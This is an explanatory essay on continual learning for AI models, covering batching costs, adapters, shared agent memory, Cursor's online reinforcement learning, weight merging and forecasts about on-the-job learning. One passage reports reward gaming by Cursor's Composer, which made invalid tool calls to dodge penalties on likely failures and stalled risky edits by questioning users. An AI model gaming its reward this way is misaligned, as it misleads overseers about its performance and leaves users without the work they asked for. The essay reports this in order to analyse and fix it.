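A firm that trains its own version of a model also has to run it, which can cost far more than the training. To produce a token, a chip reads weights from its memory and does arithmetic with them. Reading is slow compared with the arithmetic, so operators read each weight once and use it for a whole batch of requests. Customers whose models have different weights can't share a batch in this way.

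In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only in batches of more than 2,400 requests, and that one person with a private set of weights might pay a penalty of 100 times or more. A rough calculation supports both figures. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token. In the time an Nvidia H100 chip takes to read one weight, it can do the arithmetic for about 295 uses of a weight. A large batch uses nearly all the weights, so reading and arithmetic take equally long when the batch size is

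$$B^* = 295 \times \frac{671}{37} \approx 5{,}350.$$

A single request needs only 37 billion weights, but the chip uses each of them once and could have used it 295 times.

| Requests running at once on the same weights | Cost per token compared with a full batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 300 times |
| 100 | about 50 times |
| 1,000 | about 5 times |
| 5,350 | the same |

These are upper estimates, because the calculation leaves out the memory used by each request's context, which often keeps real batches smaller. They still show that a firm running more copies at once pays less for each. If running a shared copy costs $10,000 a year, a firm with a thousand copies working at once on its own weights would pay about $50,000 for each, less than an engineer's $100,000. A firm with one copy would pay about $3 million.

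Adapters avoid most of this cost. Requests from many customers can share the original weights $W$, so the chip needs to read only the small tables $B$ and $A$ separately for each customer. Small firms can therefore afford their own adapters, but probably not their own full set of weights. However, LoRA adapters have less room than full weights to store what a copy learns in a year of work.

### Weights for each customer

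Google's Vertex AI service already lets customers create their own adapters for Gemini models with LoRA, according to Transformer. But these adapters do not necessarily keep learning from each day's work. Tablan and colleagues consider the costs of updating weights prohibitive for many organisations.

Several groups are trying to reduce those costs. Jessy Lin, who led the work on sparse memory finetuning, has since co-founded Engram. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, she argues that models now lack understanding of particular jobs more than they lack raw intelligence, and that training should put this context into the weights. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, describes a joint system from Trajectory and Baseten. The system finds failures in records of a model's work, trains adapters on them, merges the adapters into the model and checks the result before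 release. The eventual aim is to serve different versions to different users. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate training run. A second network reads a user's latest interactions, updates a compact summary of that user and produces a new adapter, using resources that don't grow with the length of the user's history.

Javed wants separate weights so he can teach his own version of a model without competing with 100,000 other users. He says the coding company Cursor currently updates its models from large batches of many users' data. Separate weights would also make copies less alike and perhaps less likely to make the same mistakes.

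Patel expects separate weights to tie customers to their suppliers, because switching to another company's model would be like firing an employee with months of experience and training a replacement. Stored notes are easier to move, since one model can often use notes that another wrote. An adapter fits only the weights it was trained with, so even a new version of the same model may require a new one. A firm can train the new adapter on records of its copies' work, but it may have to start again if it kept only the old adapter.

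## Pooling what many copies learn

An adapter trained at one firm doesn't help copies that work elsewhere. If a thousand copies of a model each spend a year at a different firm, they gather a thousand years of experience, but each copy can draw on only its own year. Pooling gives every copy what individual copies have learned. Bostrom imagined a billion copies doing this every hour. *What fully automated firms will look like* lists perfect knowledge transfer among the advantages of AI firms, but today's methods all lose some of what copies have learned.

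Suppose one copy discovers that a widely used accounting program rejects any invoice dated 29 February. It can write a note for the others. The developer can also add the record of the job to the training data for the next version of the model. Or each copy can train its weights on its own work, and the developer can merge the weights. Notes help only copies that retrieve them at the right moment, and they work best for what a model can put into words. Retraining and merging can also pass on habits that nobody has described, but both are more likely to preserve lessons that many copies have learned.

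### Notes that many agents share

Much of what a copy writes down is useful to only one customer. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system for sharing the rest. Each user's agent keeps a private list of that user's preferences and another list of procedures that worked. Only the procedures go into the shared pool, after a model replaces the details of the original job with general terms. A shared entry might tell an agent to check which date format the user wants, and the agent then looks up the format in its own user's preferences.

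One test used recorded web pages and 20 simulated users. Each website's practice tasks went to one user and its test tasks to another, so no agent had practiced on the sites in its test. The model Qwen 3.6-27B took the right step 36.9% of the time without memory, 43.1% with its own memory and 47.2% when it could also use the shared pool. The other three models gained between 2.4 and 3.8 percentage points from sharing.

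This arrangement favours sharing, because other users' agents have always learned something that a given agent hasn't. Hu and colleagues then divided the same tasks among the users in other ways, so that agents had practised on more of the sites they were tested on.

| Average share of test sites covered by the agent's own experience | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 1.3 points |
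| 99% | −0.1 points |

A copy in its first week at a firm should therefore gain much more from other copies' notes than a copy that has already dealt with most of the firm's problems.

Larger pools did not always help. On a coding test, a pool that only grew reached between 462 and 493 entries, and agents using it scored 65.7 out of 100 on average. When a model revised and merged entries, the pool had 40 entries or fewer and the average score was 69.3. An agent could read only five entries per task, so near-duplicates probably crowded out useful advice. In one of the three sets of tasks, the revised pool shrank to a single entry, yet that set had the highest score of all. Perhaps the simulated users had little in common that was worth sharing.

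Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCo*, also divided notes into local and shared ones. Their agents did household tasks in simulated homes described in text. The location of a kettle stays in an agent's local memory, while the procedure of filling a kettle before heating it can go into the shared pool. To enter the pool, a lesson needs enough support from past episodes. If it worked in all $s$ of the episodes that tested it, its score is

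$$W = \frac{s}{s + 2.7},$$

and the threshold is 0.35. One success gives 0.27, which is too low, and two give 0.43. A lesson that worked twice and failed once scores 0.25, so it stays out.

In homes with unfamiliar layouts, agents succeeded 89.6% of the time with only local notes, 97.1% with only shared notes and 97.9% with both. The evidence rule cut the shared pool from 736 records to 426 and slightly raised success rates. Liao and colleagues also gave agents a fixed five local and five shared records instead of choosing records to suit the current step. The agents had more text to read, but their success rate fell by 11 points in familiar layouts and 16 in unfamiliar ones. On planning puzzles, GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the system than with no stored memory.

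Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a third system, *XferAgent*, on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, it answered 52.2% of 301 questions correctly, compared with 48.2% without memory, a difference of 12 questions. All five rival memory systems did worse than no memory, scoring between 41.9% and 47.5%. XferAgent also did worse than no memory when agents could use only their own notes, but it scored 50.8% with shared notes alone. The designers of each system ran these comparisons themselves, which may have favored their own systems, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well agents do without memory.

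Li and colleagues also found that average accuracy on 60 new questions rose with the number of agents, from 40% with two to 47% with four and 55% with eight. However, each additional agent came with 20 more practice questions, so the total experience grew too. One agent that had practised on all the questions might have done just as well.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The coding company Cursor retrains its models on the reactions of its users many times a week. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

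$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by suggesting an edit only when $p$ is above 25%.

The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. The users seem to have mainly taught the model when to suggest nothing. No single user could have taught it that as quickly, because each one rejects suggestions for many reasons.

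Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that does longer programming jobs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Its software turns users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
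4. The new version goes through a set of tests, in case it has become worse at something.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best when the training data comes from the same version being trained. Records from last month contain mistakes that the current version may no longer make.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the largest is in speed rather than quality, but they come from real customers, not a benchmark. On its page for the newer Composer 2.5, Cursor also describes releasing improved versions several times a day.

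Composer also learned to game its reward. At first, Cursor threw out any record in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to open a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was editing less and less, and they changed the reward. They argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users, who complain when the work isn't done, but this helps only if someone at the company is watching for the complaints.

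Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy and the training needs large batches. Thousands of sessions reinforce a habit that helps most programmers, but a fact about one firm's code appears in only a few sessions among billions of tokens, so it has little effect. This kind of pooling mainly makes Composer a better programmer and teaches it much less about any particular firm. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would learn more about each organisation but pool less between them.

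### Passing experience to the next generation

Cursor repeatedly updates the same model, but a developer could also save the records and use them to train a successor. In an online discussion, one commenter argued that this makes lifelong learning less important than it seems. People learn throughout their lives, but humanity's knowledge has grown over thousands of years because each generation taught the next, which then started from a better position. The commenter imagined a million copies of a future Claude model, Opus 9, each working for a week, for a total of more than 19,000 years of experience. Anthropic would then use the records to train Opus 10.

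Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, replied that accumulating experience and then training on it is not enough, because a model doesn't get smarter by training on its own outputs. He thought it more promising to let the model think about a question for a while, write up its conclusions and train only on those, but he expected this to work only up to a point. Some conclusions would be wrong, training would lock them in, and the model would make more mistakes by reasoning from them. He expected such a system to get worse over many generations, and doubted that it could build up knowledge the way mathematicians did for centuries without software to check their proofs.

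A short calculation supports the first part of his reply. If a model $p_\theta$ produces the training text, a new model $q$ fits that text best when it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\log q(y)\big],$$

and the maximum is at $q = p_\theta$. With unlimited samples, then, the best possible student is identical to its teacher. Byrnes had at first expected the outputs to become narrower, but he accepted another commenter's point that in this ideal case nothing would change at all.

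Records of real work contain more than the model's outputs, though. Suppose a model deals with a certain error by restarting the server 80% of the time and clearing the cache 20% of the time. Restarting works in 10% of cases and clearing the cache in 90%. If the developer trains the next generation only on attempts that worked, it will clear the cache

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 69\%$$

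of the time, and the generation after that 95%. The model already knew both fixes, and the server's behaviour supplied the information about which one to prefer.

Now suppose that nobody checks the server and the model judges its own work. If it wrongly approves 90% of restarts but approves only half of the cache fixes, restarts rise from 80% to 88% in the next generation and then to 93%. This is the process Byrnes worries about. One answer in the discussion was that agents doing serious work would run experiments and have people review the results. On this view, a developer would train on the finished product, much as students learn from textbooks rather than other people's laboratory notebooks.

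Both arguments seem right about different kinds of work. Programs can be tested, so a developer can discard most bad lessons before training a model on the rest. Advice to merge two companies may take years to prove wrong, and by then several generations of models could have learned from it. Composer's invented tool errors show that people need to monitor even frequent feedback from real users. New generations also arrive too slowly to use much local knowledge. For example, a record that a ship is half-empty is no use a month later, when the ship has left.

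### Averaging weights

Retraining requires the developer to gather everyone's records in one place. Federated averaging avoids this. The developer sends the same weights $\theta_0$ to $k$ copies. Each copy trains on its own records and sends back its new weights $\theta_i$, but not the records. The developer averages these weights and sends out the result to start another round. *MIN-Merging* (2025) notes that researchers have borrowed the averaging step from federated learning to merge separately trained models.

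The difference between a copy's new weights and the original ones, $v_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$, is its task vector. Averaging all the copies' weights gives

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i.$$

Suppose every copy learns the same lesson, which changes the weights by $a$, and copy $i$ also learns something of its own, which changes them by $u_i$. Then $v_i = a + u_i$, and

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a + u_i) = \theta_0 + a + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i.$$

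The shared lesson $a$ keeps its full size because all $k$ copies contribute it, while each private lesson $u_i$ shrinks to $1/k$. In general, a lesson that $m$ copies learned keeps $m/k$ of its effect on the weights.

Suppose the tiny invoice model starts with $w = 15$, $g = 15$ and $s = 0$, so it gives the right answer of 30 days for Germany but 15 days instead of 10 for Switzerland. Ten copies are in use, and only one has a Swiss customer. If that copy trains only the Swiss weight, $s$ falls to −5 and its answer becomes correct. Averaging the ten copies' weights then brings $s$ to −0.5, so they all give 14.5 days for Switzerland.

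The developer could add the changes together instead of averaging them, which would preserve the one copy's lesson in full. But if all ten copies had Swiss customers and learned the same thing, $s$ would fall to −50, and the merged model would give Swiss customers −35 days to pay. No single scale works for both lessons that all the copies learn and lessons that only one learns.

Repeating the rounds gradually restores a private lesson. The copy with the Swiss customer starts the second round at 14.5 days, corrects its answer to 10 again and moves the average a little further. After $r$ rounds the remaining error is

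$$5\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^r$$

days, as long as no other copy changes the Swiss weight. With ten copies, the error halves in about 7 rounds, but with a thousand it takes about 700. *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022) accordingly expects simple averaging to do worse on models that have finished training on different data than in federated learning, where copies synchronise after every round.

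Better merging rules can help. A method called TIES discards small changes as noise. Where models have pushed a weight in opposite directions, it averages only the changes in the direction with the larger total change. If nine copies left the Swiss weight alone, TIES can exclude them from the average and keep the tenth copy's full −5. In a large network, however, most weights affect many skills, so other copies will probably have changed the same ones.

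A real network's output isn't a simple sum of its weights, so shrinking a change in the weights to a tenth of its size may destroy a skill or hardly affect it. Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, tested this on a network that sorts pictures into 100 categories. They trained one version on pictures with a small coloured square whose colour gave away the category, and another on pictures with a patch of black and white noise that did the same. Each version was right more than 98.5% of the time when its own clue was present.

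When two versions trained on different clues were merged, the ability to use either clue fell rapidly as the other version's share of the mixture grew. Two versions trained on the same clue kept it after merging, and accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. Versions trained one after the other merged better than those trained side by side, though they still lost much of what they did not share. Copies working at different firms learn side by side, which is the less favourable case. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) had already proposed the same pattern for language models, with merging preserving shared knowledge and tending to erase the rest.

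Developers use merging in real products. *Command A* (2025) describes how teams at Cohere built a model by creating separate experts in different subjects and then merging them. With only a few experts, the merged model keeps a sizeable fraction of each one's changes, and the developer can adjust how much each contributes. A thousand copies that had each learned about one customer would be much harder to combine.

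### Ten thousand merged models

The largest study of how merging improves with more models comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They trained specialists in nine domains, namely five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. They did this for base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights and tested 10,866 merged combinations. For a given size of base model, the average loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) followed

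$$L(k) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{k + b},$$

where $k$ is the number of specialists merged, $L_\infty$ is a floor that the loss approaches, and $A$ and $b$ are constants. Larger base models had lower floors.

Because $b$ is small, the first few specialists bring most of the benefit. If $b$ is zero, merging five specialists achieves 80% of the improvement that an unlimited number would bring over a single one, and merging nine achieves 89%. Wang and colleagues found that the curve flattened at about five or six. They also report that merging performed nearly as well as training one model on all the domains together, while using a tiny fraction of the compute.

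In their explanation of the formula, each task vector differs from the average task vector $\mu$, and averaging $k$ of them shrinks the random differences. The floor is roughly the loss of the model $\theta_0 + \mu$. So merging more specialists brings the model closer to the average of what they learned, rather than to the sum. A lesson that only one specialist in a thousand has learned makes up a thousandth of $\mu$, and adding more specialists in the same mix won't increase that share.

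The study is weak evidence about learning on the job, because its specialists were trained on prepared problems rather than on experience from work. In the main experiments, all nine started from the same base model and trained with the same settings. They had tens of thousands of selected problems in mathematics, science or programming, with solutions written by a single model, DeepSeek-R1. A copy working at an insurer might see four quarterly failures a year, some with the wrong explanation, and another insurer may need the opposite fix. Nine specialists are also far fewer than a thousand copies. The law predicts how quickly the benefits of merging level off, but not whether copies in deployment would learn anything worth merging.

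### A thousand copies or a million

Even if pooling worked perfectly, more copies would not bring proportionally more learning. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a future, suggested to him by the researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents do different jobs and bring what they learn back to a central model, which absorbs it in batches through distillation. Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed.

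Some simple probability agrees with him up to a point. If a problem turns up in a fraction $f$ of jobs, and $n$ copies each do one job, the chance that at least one of them meets it is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

| How often the problem occurs | Chance that one of 1,000 copies meets it | Chance that one of 1,000,000 copies meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 job in 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 job in 10,000 | 10% | nearly 100% |
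| 1 job in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 63% |

The XferAgent experiment with two, four and eight agents had diminishing returns built in, because the agents drew their practice questions from the same pool of 105. On average, two agents would have seen about 36 different questions, four about 60 and eight about 86. The first two would therefore have added about 18 new questions each, and the last four fewer than 7 each.

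Beyond a certain number, then, extra copies mostly contribute rare events, whose value depends on the work. An office that can already handle the hundred most common complaints gains little from learning to handle the next one. In scientific research, one strange result noticed by a single copy could be worth more than everything else the copies found that year. Averaging a million copies would shrink that lesson to a millionth of its size. A shared note can pass it on in full, unless the pool's rules exclude results seen only once.

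### March's organisation

Pooling can also make a group learn less, because it makes the members more alike. The best-known demonstration is a simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991). The model has 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. An organisation has 50 members, who start with random beliefs about these facts, and a "code" of accepted beliefs, which starts blank. In every period, members replace some of their beliefs with the code's, and the code moves towards the majority view of the members whose beliefs match more of the facts than its own do. This continues until everyone agrees, whether or not they are right.

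The organisation ended up knowing most when the code learned quickly from members and members conformed slowly to the code. Adopting the code usually helps a member, because the code is more accurate than the average person. But the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. If everyone conforms within a few periods, members may give up correct beliefs before the code has learned them.

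A simpler version has an exact solution. Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduces the world to one fact, about which the code and all members but one are wrong. In each period, the code learns the truth from that member with probability $q$. If it fails to, the member may still give in to the code, with probability $p$. Let $P$ be the chance that the truth wins in the end. Either the code learns it now, or the code doesn't, the member holds out and the situation repeats:

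$$P = q + (1-q)(1-p)P, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{q}{p + q - pq}.$$

If $q$ is 0.3 and members conform slowly, with $p = 0.1$, the truth wins 81% of the time. It wins 46% of the time at $p = 0.5$ and only 30% of the time at $p = 1$, when members always conform at once. The number of other members makes no difference, since none of them knows the truth.

Copies that load the same shared notes at the start of every session, and always follow them, have a $p$ close to 1. They also begin with less variety than March's members, because they have the same weights. But March's members had no direct contact with reality, while a copy that follows a bad note may see the job fail. A firm can also keep records of old sessions, so a belief that a copy has dropped isn't necessarily lost.

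Later simulations suggest some remedies. *A computational study explaining processes underlying phase transition* (2018) confirms March's finding that a mix of fast and slow learners does better than members who all learn at the same average rate. An operator could easily create such a mix with copies by running a tenth of them without the shared notes, then compare the results. But the same study found that faster conformity worked better when more of the members' initial beliefs were wrong. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, another extension of March's model, finds that experimentation helps in moderation and that an organisation should be strict about whose beliefs shape the code.

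March's warning has reached people who design AI agents. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which proposes a library of written procedures for agents that develop software, acknowledges that an organisation with a procedure for nearly everything might become very efficient at second-rate methods. To preserve exploration, it relies partly on agents having to work out their own procedure when the library has none. But once the library contains a mediocre procedure, the copies will keep using it unless somebody gives them a reason to try something else.

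### Customers' secrets and false lessons

Customers may object to pooling even when it works, because some lessons contain sensitive information. A note that a popular accounting program rejects invoices dated 29 February is harmless, but competitors might be interested in a note that a named insurer can't process claims in the last week of the quarter. XferAgent removes the original task, the final answer and the full record of the work before it shares a lesson, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't formally guarantee privacy. Federated averaging leaves the records where they are, but the weight changes depend on those records and can sometimes reveal parts of them.

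Sharing private details can also make the work worse. In one version of their system, Hu and colleagues let agents see other users' preferences, labeled each preference with its user, and told the agents not to apply them. Some agents applied them anyway. With the model Gemma 4-26B, the score on the coding test fell from 57.6 to 50.1.

One possible rule is to share a lesson only after copies at several customers have learned it independently. This would hide most facts about individual customers and filter out many flukes. It would also discard anything that only one copy has discovered, which is much the same loss that averaging causes.

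A false lesson does more harm in a shared pool than in one copy's notes, because every copy may use it. When Hu and colleagues based their web agents' notes on the agents' own attempts instead of more reliable human demonstrations, success fell by 5.9 points for agents with shared notes and by 1.5 points for agents with only their own. Part of this difference arose because the shared notes were usually about the site being tested, so agents had more reason to rely on them.

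Some systems therefore check lessons before accepting them. In *CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents running on small models send records of their work to a larger model, which draws out lessons and sends guidance back to all of them. Lessons from weak agents need a score of at least 0.75 to enter the pool, compared with 0.60 for lessons from strong agents. But the score starts from the larger model's stated confidence, so its confident mistakes can still enter the pool.

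Agreement between copies is weaker evidence than it looks. Twenty supporting episodes would give a lesson a score of 0.88 under MemCo's rule, which treats them as separate votes. If all twenty come from copies that misread the same manual in the same way, they are little stronger evidence than one. Counting successful jobs rather than opinions, as MemCo does, helps because a job can fail even when every copy expected it to work. Someone may also deliberately corrupt a pool with false feedback. Averaging limits a single dishonest customer's influence to $1/k$ of the result, but a person who controls hundreds of accounts can exceed that limit.

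Removing a false lesson is easiest in shared notes. MemCo automatically drops a record when new evidence pushes its score below the threshold. Retrained or merged weights have no entry to delete, so the developer has to train against the mistake or go back to an earlier version. If a new version were released every five hours, a false lesson discovered after a week would be more than 30 versions old, and going back would also undo every good lesson learned since.

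## When copying beats the way institutions pass on knowledge

Suppose a thousand firms each need someone to run their billing. If they hire newcomers, a thousand people have to learn the job. If they use copies of a model, the developer can teach the model the parts that are the same at every firm just once, but each copy still has to learn its own firm's exceptions, which current models do poorly. Whether copying works better depends mostly on how much of the job is the same everywhere and how quickly copies learn the rest.

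### A simple model

Let $N$ be the number of workplaces and $L$ the number of months a newcomer takes to learn the job. Let $s$ be the share of that learning that is common to all the workplaces, and $r$ the speed at which a copy learns the local part, compared with a person. People then need $NL$ worker-months of learning in total. Copies learn the common part only once, so they need

$$sL + \frac{N(1-s)L}{r}.$$

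The values here are invented to illustrate the formula. With 1,000 workplaces, $L = 6$ and $s = 0.7$, people need 6,000 worker-months. Copies that learn local matters as fast as people do ($r = 1$) need $4.2 + 1{,}800$, or about 1,804 worker-months, so people need about 3.3 times as many. If the copies learn local matters at a tenth of human speed ($r = 0.1$), they need about 18,004 worker-months, about 3 times as many as people.

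Dividing the human total by the copies' total gives the advantage of copying:

$$A = \frac{1}{\dfrac{s}{N} + \dfrac{1-s}{r}}.$$

At $r = 1$, $A$ stays below $1/(1-s)$ because $s/N$ is always greater than zero. In this example, $A$ would be just under 3.34 even with a million workplaces. Computer engineers call the same formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program can run when processors can share only part of its work.

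When there are many workplaces, copying AI expertise works better than passing knowledge between people if $r$, the copies' learning speed relative to a human's, is greater than about $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of the job that is the same everywhere. For example, if that share is 70%, the copies need to learn the rest at just over 30% of human speed.

| Share of the job common to all workplaces | $A$ at $r = 0.1$ | $A$ at $r = 1$ | $A$ at $r = 10$ |
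|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.14 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 70% | 0.33 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 20 | 168 |

An $r$ of 10 or more is plausible for anything a firm has in writing, since a model can read years of messages in minutes. For things nobody has recorded, $r$ may be close to zero. Most jobs involve both, and the slow part largely determines the overall $r$. If copies learn half of the local part ten times faster than people and the other half ten times slower, their overall $r$ is about 0.2.

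### Money, experienced hires and stale knowledge

The model's totals are in months of learning, not money. At the earlier rough prices of $10,000 a year for a copy and $100,000 for an engineer, 18,004 copy-months cost about $15 million and 6,000 engineer-months cost $50 million. A copy can therefore be cheaper to train even if it learns ten times more slowly. But it would take 18 months to learn the local part, while a person learns the whole job in six, and the firm would have to deal with the copy's mistakes in the meantime. Faster chips won't shorten that time if the copy has to learn from billing system failures that happen only four times a year.

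The comparison is also unfair to people because an experienced engineer already knows the common part, which a university and her former employers paid for her to learn. A firm that hires her pays only for the local part, so at $r = 1$ copies save it no learning. The 3.3 figure therefore applies better to a country training a new workforce than to a firm recruiting from an existing one. Staff turnover favors copying, since a firm has to train a replacement whenever somebody leaves.

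Local knowledge also goes out of date. Suppose a tenth of it does so every month. A person who can learn all of it in 1.8 months keeps up easily. A copy with $r = 0.1$ learns only about 5.6% of it a month, so it never masters the job. Its knowledge levels off at 56% of the total, where as much goes out of date each month as the copy learns.

Pooling improves the copies' position, because some knowledge is neither universal nor unique to one workplace. Say that 70% of the job is common to everyone, 20% is common to groups of 50 similar firms, and 10% is unique. If copies within each group can share what they learn without loss, they need

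$$4.2 + \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1{,}000 \times 1.2}{50} + 1{,}000 \times 0.6\right)$$

worker-months. At $r = 1$ that is about 628, and copying is 9.6 times cheaper rather than 3.3. At $r = 0.1$ it is about 6,244, or almost the same as for people. Today's pooling methods fall well short of this, and merging in particular tends to lose what only a few copies have learned.

No evidence so far gives a reliable value for $s$ or $r$ in a real occupation. The benchmarks of stored notes mostly compare a system with and without memory, rather than comparing it with a new employee. People who forecast the effects of AI therefore have to guess these values, and many of their disagreements come from guessing differently.

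### Patel's two-stage forecast

Patel (June 2025) thought that AI would have a smaller effect than many people expected until it could learn on the job, and an enormous one afterwards. He had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he could not get them to improve as his human editors had. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed it to a model, its next suggestions suited his taste better, but this improvement was lost when the session ended. He guessed that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

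In December, Patel argued that the common share $s$ is lower than AI researchers tend to think. He described a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel objected that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a separate training process for every small task like this isn't worthwhile. In his view, people are valuable because they don't need a training process built for each task.

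Patel also argued that AI companies would have no reason to pay, as they do, for elaborate practice environments where models learn to use browsers and spreadsheets if models were about to learn such skills at work. This seems too strong. Teaching a common skill once costs $sL$, while having each of $N$ copies learn it separately costs $NsL$, so a developer might well pay for the environments even if its models learned as fast as people. Patel accepted this for common tools, and his argument applies better to skills that only a few customers need.

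The second half of Patel's forecast assumes that $r$ reaches human level and that copies can combine what they learn. One AI would then learn every job in the economy at once, and he thought it might soon amount to a superintelligence without further advances in algorithms. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032. In December he thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

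In the simple model at $r = 1$, copying cuts the training needed for a job with $s = 0.7$ to about a third. This gain isn't explosive because the model counts only the training needed for jobs that people already do. Patel is interested in what a single system could do with all those skills together, such as noticing that a trick from insurance solves a problem in shipping. This could be worth far more than the reduction in training, but it requires both copies that learn quickly and a way to pool their lessons that preserves the rare ones.

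### Is learning speed the bottleneck?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's June essay but thought the gap between models and people was one of degree. In his view, people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting a lot from one case. Models can do the same through reinforcement learning, but they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, though he thought they were improving at both. He also thought that for most useful tasks, something other than weakness at learning on the job was holding models back.

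Greenblatt also estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and he expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ soon, which is about 3,300 lifetimes. If an AI could learn as well as the best humans with the same amount of computation as a brain, it would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. He expected developers to automate AI research before reaching that point, by training on far more data than any person sees and deploying many copies of the resulting AI. In the simple model, this means making up for a low $r$ by moving as much as possible into the common part.

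Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI programmers to speed up the research needed for it. Patel found this implausible and compared it to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. A million copies of a researcher who can't learn as a child does, he argued, would have to solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades. But a researcher doesn't need to have an ability to work out how to build it. Copies could do a lot of useful research on learning if experiments quickly showed which ideas worked. They would struggle most where the research depended on judgment that takes years to acquire.

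Anthropic's leaders have been more optimistic about timing. Transformer reports that in August 2025 Dario Amodei described continual learning as probably less difficult than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By early December 2026 this had not clearly happened. All the systems in *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, ran on fixed weights, and in August Patel was still describing continual learning as something to come. Cursor retrains its model every few hours, but that mainly improves the model's general programming ability. "Satisfying" is vague enough that Douglas could count better use of notes, but most people would not have understood it that way.

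Amodei's argument depends less on a breakthrough. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he called in-context learning a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived form of learning on the job. A million tokens might take a person days or weeks to read. He thought in-context learning and the broad knowledge from training might together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would at least get most of the way there. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

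Amodei's best evidence was programming, where customers rarely complained that Claude Code hadn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase acts as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it means that reading can teach a model what a new employee would take six months to learn.

Both of them can be right, because $r$ is high for work that leaves a good written record and low for work that doesn't. They disagree about how much other work resembles programming. When Patel asked about video editing, Amodei imagined a model that studied earlier interviews, past edits and the audience's reactions, and questioned Patel and his staff. This would teach the model some of what a human editor picks up in six months, but not the reasons behind edits that Patel can't explain, unless it could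 infer them from examples. Amodei guessed that such an editor was one to three years away, at roughly even odds.

### Large effects without learning on the job

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that models don't need to learn as people do, and that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for AI's current path. He expects bigger and better systems to produce something users can't distinguish from human learning. A model that can take in enough of a user's history at the start of each job might seem to remember it, though the evidence on stored notes supports this more for facts than for judgment.

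Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks even models stuck near the level of mid-2025 would transform the economy, with companies redesigning work around what the models do well instead of waiting for one that fits an existing job. He suspects Patel could have taught a model his style with a good collection of edited examples. When a model undoes an earlier improvement because its summary left out the reason for it, Mowshowitz suggests putting the reason in a code comment, where the model will see it again.

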